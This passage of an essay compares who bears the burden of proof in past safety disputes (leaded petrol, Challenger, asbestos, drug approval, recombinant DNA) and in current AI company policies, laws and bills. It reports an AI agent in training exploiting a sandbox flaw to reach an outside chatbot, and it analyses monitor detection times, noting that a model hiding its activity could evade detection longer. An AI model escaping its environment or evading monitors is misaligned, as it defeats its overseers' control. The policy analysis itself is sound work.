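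Yet Amodei says that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack persuaded him, and doesn't credit a better plan. The MIRI researchers and Lifland's group already believed that AI was extremely dangerous, and might have written their plans even if no builder had asked.

Other evidence suggests that the companies carried on as before. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) argues that the leading companies did nothing resembling a slowdown after their chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models within weeks of endorsing pacing in September 2026. The piece was written before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which is at least one action consistent with its endorsement of pacing.

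Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes a gradual change inside the company, which was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. In effect, the people who wanted caution had the burden of proof. This is one former employee's account, but Amodei maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

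Competition alone could explain all of this. A company afraid of its rivals would probably have kept going even if the 2023 letter had included a perfect plan. We can't test this, and outsiders don't know which proposals the companies discussed in private or why they rejected them. We also don't know whether an early pause would have built support for later ones or weakened it if nothing visibly went wrong.

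Anthropic has said that it used the six-week delay to secure its next model and improve the model's alignment. If it publishes what its staff changed in those weeks and how much difference the changes made, others will be able to judge what a longer delay might be worth.

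## How did the burden of proof work in earlier technology disputes?

Other builders paused products over safety before AI companies did. On May 5, 1925, the makers of leaded petrol stopped selling it, and two weeks later the US Surgeon General invited company officials, doctors and labour leaders to discuss its dangers. In that dispute, and in later ones over the space shuttle *Challenger* and asbestos, the people who feared harm ended up having to prove it. American drug companies and the first genetic engineers, by contrast, had to show that their work was safe.

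### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking, which makes them more efficient. It went on sale in 1923, and workers at plants that made or mixed it soon died of lead poisoning. Everyone at the 1925 conference agreed that those deaths had to stop, but they disagreed about whether exhaust fumes would harm the public.

Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol immediately if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public", but said it would not give up such a useful product because of opinions. A New York hospital director proposed instead that Ethyl withhold the product "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes both men, neither of whom said what would count as proof.

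Kehoe's rule prevailed in January 1926, when a committee of seven experts found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. That wording made selling it the default. Since sales had already stopped, the committee could just as well have asked whether there were good grounds for resuming them. Ethyl was selling leaded petrol again by June.

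The committee warned that wider use might cause slow poisoning that its short study could not detect, and it wanted the research to continue. The Public Health Service refused to fund the research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Lead companies built Kehoe a laboratory, paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary and financed most of his studies. Ethyl had promised to stop if someone found a danger, and Kehoe, its own consultant, now did most of the research into whether there was one.

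The supposed lack of an alternative helped Ethyl, though nobody seems to have told the critics that they had to offer one. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who discovered the additive's effect, said in 1925 that no other known material could produce the same effect. A few years earlier he had promoted blends of petrol and alcohol for the same purpose.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe in 1965. Kehoe held that some lead in the body was normal, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that they were safe below a certain threshold. Patterson replied that a typical level isn't necessarily a natural one. He estimated that air contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, compared with about 1 microgram in American cities. Kehoe thought 100 micrograms was safe. City air was therefore at 1% of Kehoe's limit but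 2,000 times Patterson's estimate of the natural level.

Patterson had shown that the people Kehoe treated as normal were already contaminated, which removed a major reason for presuming that they were safe, although he hadn't shown that city air made anyone ill. Other researchers then looked for subtler harm. Herbert Needleman reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQ scores. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) asked why it took 2 years to put lead into petrol and 60 to get it out.

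By the early 1970s, American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in their petrol. As refiners cut back between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. That estimate depends on a long series of statistical assumptions, but a loss one-tenth as large would still be a very large harm.

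Only some of this harm resulted from putting the burden of proof on critics. Scientists in 1926 may have lacked the tools to detect small effects on children's intelligence, and a ban would have meant less efficient cars. The most avoidable mistake was probably ending the public research, because independent scientists might well have found the harm decades earlier without a halt to sales.

### The night before *Challenger*

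NASA normally put the burden of proof on builders by requiring contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly. On January 27, 1986, the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, the burden shifted during a conference call to those arguing against the launch.

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff to close the gaps in time. On the coldest previous flight, when the seals were at 53°F, hot gas had escaped past some of them and left jet-black soot. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

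They had therefore offered a concrete alternative, which gave their opponents something to attack. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He reportedly asked, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy later said people had taken the remark out of context. It was an exaggeration, because January afternoons in Florida are usually warmer than 53°F.

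Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify his concerns when asked. He also had to explain why gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, first opposed the launch, then supported it after a senior colleague told him to put on his "management hat". Lund testified that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work" and that he had not noticed until days later that the roles had switched.

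Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that if Boisjoly had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. Boisjoly only needed to show that the risk was too high, and the records of earlier flights could have helped him.

The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission also counted the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all 4 cold flights would be among the 7 with damage is

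(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1/304.

The Commission's comparison of cold and warm launches somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature dividing them after seeing the data. But in 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the pre-launch records to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

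Under the formula for temporary restrictions, the engineers should have had to prove little. If losing the shuttle and its crew was only 100 times as bad as a short delay, waiting was better whenever it would lower the chance of disaster by more than about 1 percentage point. The statisticians estimated that waiting would have lowered it by about 11 points.

Other things went wrong besides the reversed burden. George Hardy, the NASA official who was appalled by the engineers' recommendation, also said that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the flight by standing firm, but the Commission concluded that its managers gave in to please a major customer. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would have waited if he had known. The Commission's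 remark that NASA seemed to be making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe referred to a different company's worries about ice on the launch pad, which played no part in the accident.

All seven crew members died, and no shuttle flew for another 32 months. Mulloy's feared delay until April would have been much shorter.

### Asbestos and the milder alternatives

Hardly anyone doubted that asbestos was dangerous, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost because it had not done enough to rule out alternatives to a ban.

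The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and banned almost all products containing it in 1989. It expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less. It estimated the cost at $450 million to $800 million, which is about $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

Companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The 1976 chemicals law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, but the agency had compared a total ban with no further regulation. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest option and calculated the costs and benefits of each one before moving to the next. Under the ruling, the agency could ban asbestos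 only if no milder option would give adequate protection.

Some of the court's criticism was fair. Banning asbestos pipes would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, and the likely replacements also carried cancer risks, which the EPA had refused to assess. The judges were right that "a death is a death" whichever product causes it, so a regulator choosing between products has to compare their risks.

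Brakes were a harder case because they accounted for more than two-thirds of the lives the ban would save, at a comparatively low cost. The court praised the EPA's evidence about them and accepted that manufacturers already had safe asbestos-free brakes for most new cars. It still rejected this part of the ban, because the EPA had not shown that milder rules would fail or studied whether asbestos-free linings would cause crashes in older cars.

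The ruling divided the burden differently for dangerous substitutes and milder regulations. Companies first had to produce credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, and the EPA then had to respond. But the EPA had to investigate every milder regulation, whether or not a company had proposed it. The rule for substitutes seems much more workable. If it also covered milder regulations, a company that preferred warning labels to a ban could provide evidence that labels work, and the regulator could respond to that specific proposal.

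The EPA had to ask the court which parts of its ban had survived (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The court had left in place mainly the bans on new uses and on a few products that companies no longer sold. According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA did not try to prohibit another chemical under the law after this defeat, and lawyers long thought the law had no practical force.

American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by 2020, largely because of lawsuits, workplace rules and public fear. The ruling therefore probably led to fewer asbestos deaths than the EPA's estimate suggests. It may have done more harm by discouraging action on other chemicals, but that harm can't be measured because nobody knows which bans the agency would otherwise have proposed.

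Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. It also required companies to wait for the EPA's decision before making a new chemical. Previously, they could start after 90 days unless the agency intervened. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk.

In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. Industry groups called the ban too strict, and unions and health groups called it too weak. The same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed all their challenges on November 19, 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, because none had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. The judges didn't consider whether the ban was justified. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the status quo won. That had meant continued sales in 1991, but this time it meant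 that the ban stayed in force.

The reform has not settled how much the EPA must show. In September 2026, another panel of the court struck down a rule that had prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026).

### Drugs that have to work

American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938, but under the original law a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was insufficient and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time.

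Doctors elsewhere then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors samples for supposed trials. Kelsey's main specific worry had been nerve damage, and she had not predicted the birth defects. She could still protect people from them because Merrell had to supply the evidence and she only had to find it inadequate.

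Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and they could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. People who doubt a drug don't have to suggest another treatment. The company usually has to show only that its drug does what the label says, not that it is better than existing ones.

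The law also applied to drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 older products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had nevertheless made patients worse off. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used a statistical model based on the size of the market to predict that the earlier rate would have continued without the law, so he blamed the law for the whole difference of about 25 a year. He also thought doctors had been fairly quick to abandon useless drugs before 1962, which left little for the law to improve. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

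Critics replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing products. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a serious loss, but much of the decline had other causes.

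Another complaint was the "drug lag", the delay before Americans got medicines that Europeans already had. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who made the phrase famous, estimated that the British heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Then British doctors found that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Yet Wardell was partly right, because related drugs turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and some Americans probably died because the FDA was slow to approve them.

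The FDA later became much faster at reviewing drugs while still requiring proof. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the harm that people blamed on the burden of proof had apparently come from a shortage of reviewers.

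### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment even though nobody could show that it was dangerous.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. They wanted time for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the hazards and write guidelines, and for an international meeting early the next year.

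About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. Ordinary laboratory precautions were enough for the safest experiments. Riskier ones required sealed equipment and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

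Biologists had a lighter burden than proving that an experiment was safe. They only had to match it to the right level of containment, which they could do before anyone knew how dangerous the experiment was.

Researchers then tested some of their fears. At the NIH, scientists working in a maximum-containment laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH, which had issued strict guidelines in 1976, began relaxing them within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

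Most of the original worry turned out to be unfounded, and the precautions delayed particular experiments by months or a few years, though they did not prevent a new industry from forming. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to copy the human insulin gene, which required the highest level of containment. The team flew to a British military laboratory to do the work, but its samples were contaminated and it came home with rat insulin. The company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't restrict, and its insulin went on sale in 1982. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

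Asilomar also had critics who thought it did too little. The biologists set the agenda themselves and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to make weapons with these techniques, which a voluntary pause among university scientists could not have stopped.

### What five famous cases leave out

| Case | Who had to persuade | While the evidence was unclear | Demand for an alternative |
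|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Critics | Sales continued after a one-year pause | None, though Ethyl said no other additive would work |
| *Challenger* | Builders on paper, critics in practice | NASA launched | Engineers offered one and NASA rejected it |
| Asbestos, 1991 | Regulator | Most sales continued | EPA had to rule out every milder measure |
| Drugs after 1962 | Builders | The drug stayed off the market | None |
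| Recombinant DNA | Builders | Scientists waited, then worked under containment | Builders proposed one themselves |

Critics had the burden of proof in the three cases that ended worst, but people remember those cases because they ended badly, so they don't show that builders should always have the burden. Suppose that putting the burden on critics had led to 20 missed harms, and putting it on builders had led to 20 equally damaging false alarms. If historians wrote about half the missed harms but only one false alarm, readers would find ten times as many missed harms as false alarms.

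Few people remember Bendectin, for example, a morning sickness drug sold by Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States. Merrell withdrew Bendectin in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects, although the FDA had not found it unsafe. Large studies found no link, and the same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies in 2013. Many pregnant women went without an effective treatment for three decades, and nobody held a presidential inquiry into it.

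Hindsight also distorts the famous cases. Boisjoly was right about the O-rings, but NASA's managers had also heard many worries before flights that returned safely. A rule that stopped the launch whenever an engineer was uneasy might have grounded the shuttle most of the time. A fair comparison of rules would require a record of how each would have handled every warning, including the mistaken ones, and nobody has that record.

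### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI also differs from these technologies in ways that could change the lessons, including how fast it develops. The EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban, but the attack on Hugging Face came little more than three years after the release of GPT-4. If critics of an AI model had to build their case at the EPA's pace, companies would have replaced the model several times before the critics finished. A slow procedure would therefore favour whoever benefits from the default action even more than it did with asbestos.

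A voluntary pause like the one before Asilomar would probably be harder to maintain in AI. In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments, and many depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. Leading AI companies have far more money at stake and fear competitors in other countries. But Asilomar also set different precautions for different levels of danger, and that approach doesn't have to be voluntary.

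Harm from AI might also be irreversible. Removing lead from petrol could not restore what people had already lost, but it did protect later generations. If a superintelligent AI escaped human control, there might be no later generations to protect. Whether that could happen is part of the dispute, so critics can't assume it. But if it is at all plausible, waiting for proof until people have been harmed is an even worse policy for AI than it was for lead.

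Despite these differences, independent evidence still seems necessary. Kehoe's laboratory had little reason to look for harm at low doses, and AI companies control most of the information about their own models. Making companies pay for the research is sensible, but someone else should be able to choose the questions and publish the results.

A promise to stop if a product is shown to be dangerous also needs a standard of proof and someone to judge whether it has been met. Ethyl promised to stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed it was dangerous, then spent decades disputing whether anyone had. Amodei's conditional promise to stop also lacks a standard and a judge, although Anthropic, unlike Ethyl, is asking for regulation.

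Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's policy put the burden of proof in the right place, but a few hours of pressure reversed the burden. A safety critic inside an AI company therefore needs both the right policy and a way to reach the person who can stop a release. OpenAI had a similar breakdown in communication before the Hugging Face attack.

The asbestos ruling suggests a compromise about alternatives to a ban. An AI company that thinks monitoring would work as well as a ban should have to describe the monitoring and produce evidence that it would work. The regulator would then have to answer that proposal, but wouldn't have to refute every other possible measure first.

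Builders reasonably reply that regulators can be slow and that delay can kill people. The history of the FDA supports them, but it also shows that hiring more reviewers can shorten the delay without lowering the standard of proof. Reviewers of AI models would need to finish before the next model makes their work obsolete.

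## What must each side show under current company policies, laws and bills?

No U.S. federal law requires a company to show that a general-purpose AI model is safe before releasing it. President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is voluntary and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), relies largely on companies policing themselves. The binding rules, which come mainly from California and the European Union, require builders to produce evidence but not to persuade anyone outside the company before they release a model. Some proposals in Congress would change that.

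The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who must show what | To whom, and by what standard | If nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, in use since May 2025 | Anthropic, that a model can't significantly help people make weapons | Its own leaders; staff must be able to rule the danger out | Anthropic adds stricter safeguards and releases the model |
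| OpenAI's stage reviews, in use | OpenAI, that a model and its safeguards are ready for wider use | Its own reviewers and leaders, who decide what is enough | OpenAI stops training or withholds the model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers, what their safety practices are and that they follow them | The public and the state; no required level of safety | The release goes ahead, but the state can seek fines |
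| EU AI Act, enforceable for the largest models since August 2026 | Developers, that they have assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission; the code of practice lets companies define acceptable risk | The release goes ahead, but the Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |
| MONITOR Act, a bill | The developer, that its model deserves approval | A new federal regulator | The model stays unreleased |
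| FRONTIER Act, a bill | The government, that a model is dangerous enough to block | No binding federal safety standard | The release goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government, that a model is dangerous enough to block | Government evaluators inside the company gather evidence | The release goes ahead, but the developer is liable for some harms |
| Anthropic's draft bill, under revision | The government, that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge | The release goes ahead |
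| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others, filed November 2026 | The plaintiffs, that developing the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | A court in San Francisco | Development continues |

### When a company can't rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one company trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model but judged that it could not do so for Opus 4.

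This approach puts the burden of persuasion on the builder, but the question is narrow and the penalty for failing is mild. If Anthropic can't show that a model lacks the capability, it adds filters that block certain requests and protects the model better against theft, but it doesn't withhold the model. Of the versions of the precautionary principle that Stewart distinguished, this is closest to the one that requires the best available technology.

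Later evidence suggests the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Writing a good plan is apparently much easier than carrying it out. This doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because they do little harm compared with a biological attack. If a false alarm does a thousandth as much damage as a missed harm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%.

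OpenAI used the same reasoning two months after Anthropic. It treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Such a threshold becomes less informative once every leading model has crossed it. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 in its system card as having reached the threshold for known weapons, and attention had moved to a higher threshold for novel ones. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

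Anthropic has also weakened its commitments for when its safeguards fall short. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development among the features it found in company policies. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version, on the grounds that a careful company that stopped alone might leave the field to less careful ones. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that the July version recommends an industry-wide standard under which developers of fairly autonomous models would make a strong argument that the models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. This recommendation puts the burden on the builder but doesn't settle what happens if the builder can't make the argument.

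OpenAI's written rules are stricter. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company may not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a capability is "Critical", the same condition applies during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

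In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and use them to break into many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

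OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public with stronger safeguards, so even its highest danger level doesn't rule out a release. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. That gives a company in a race a reason to decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient, and the 2025 framework leaves that decision to the company.

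### What a safety case contains

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" because developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

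Normally, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts: claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, which is facts such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

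The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in its isolated environment and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also end a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

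A small safety case for the new arrangement might look like this:

- **Claim:** If a model in training reaches the internet, the company will cut it off within 20 minutes.
- **Argument:** The monitor notices within 15 minutes and orders a stop automatically, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order.
- **Evidence:** The records from September 20, and repeated timings of the stop.

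The figures add up to less than 16 minutes, which leaves a margin of more than 4 minutes. But the 15-minute figure comes from a single incident, and a model that tried to hide its activity might take much longer to detect. The 35-second figure is better supported because staff can time the stop repeatedly. The case also doesn't cover whether 20 minutes is short enough. An agent could send out stolen data in far less time, so showing that the arrangement is safe would also require an argument about what the agent could reach.

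A critic can point to any of these gaps without designing a better monitor, and the company can see which part it has to fix. This is a big advantage of safety cases over general assurances. Safety cases are also fairer to builders, because a critic who accepts the evidence and the argument has to accept the claim.

OpenAI connected this approach to its decisions in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Alignment matters much more once staff use the model outside the isolated environment, where it can access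 the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

Even a well-organised safety case can mislead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition from safety engineering that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about the "comprehensible" requirement. Writing a good safety case used to require understanding the system. Now an AI can write a coherent case that nobody in the company understands, and staff in a hurry may approve it.

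Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the case, predict what the system will do and challenge the argument. They worked out such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone. In the example above, an executive who didn't know that the 15 minutes came from one incident would presumably fail.

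### The builder as judge

In the same example, the company would choose the 20-minute limit, run the tests and decide whether the results were good enough. Singhal objects to AI companies choosing which risks to consider, setting the thresholds and judging their own precautions. An international standard for engineers defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Singhal concludes that the companies can show that a model stays within limits they set themselves, which he calls security, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable to anyone else.

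Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks for mandatory federal rules.

In a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), respondents judged AI developers and governing bodies the most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. A company that sets its own risk limit therefore decides how much risk other people will bear.

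Singhal argues that model safeguards are necessary but not sufficient, in response to the objection that companies already assess what could happen after a release. This seems right, and it also shows a limit of independent audits. An auditor who checks whether the company met its 20-minute limit can catch a false test result, but the check doesn't show whether 20 minutes is the right limit. Somebody outside the company would have to set or approve the limit, though the company's engineers could still propose it, since they know the most about the system.

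Singhal proposes that when someone reports a harm, a company that keeps its methods secret should have to show that its model did not cause it. A company that registered its training methods with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. This would give companies a strong reason to be more open. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate every computer failure that somebody blames on its model, so the person reporting the harm should first have to produce some evidence linking it to the model.

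OpenAI has suggested that companies could agree on limits together. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to show at each new level of capability that their safeguards are adequate before they go further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

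### California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

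California's law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so a company could publish a weak framework, follow it and still comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a deliberate choice. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected, so California lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

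This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows what a good standard would be. Its weakness is that models are still released by default. If a company completed its paperwork but published alarming evidence, SB 53 would give the state no power to stop the model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer may rebut this presumption but must supply the arguments. Developers of such models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks to society, and report serious incidents.

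Independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show that it complies in some other way. This is efficient because the regulator can offer one acceptable method without first refuting every possible alternative, a step the American court required in the asbestos case.

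The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, and under the code they define acceptable risk themselves. An amendment in July 2026 delayed separate duties for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028.

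Requirements that apply only when a model is released also miss some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with both laws, covers the models it releases but only some risks from models it uses internally. However, SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Those summaries may be more useful than the public reports if officials have the expertise to question them.

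### The proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the drug-style approval that Akash proposed in 2023. If the evaluators weren't satisfied, the company would have to wait, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove anything. The size of this burden would depend on the standard for approval and on how quickly the regulator worked.

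Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but officials would have little to measure it against, and a company whose model was blocked would probably complain that nobody had told it what it had to show.

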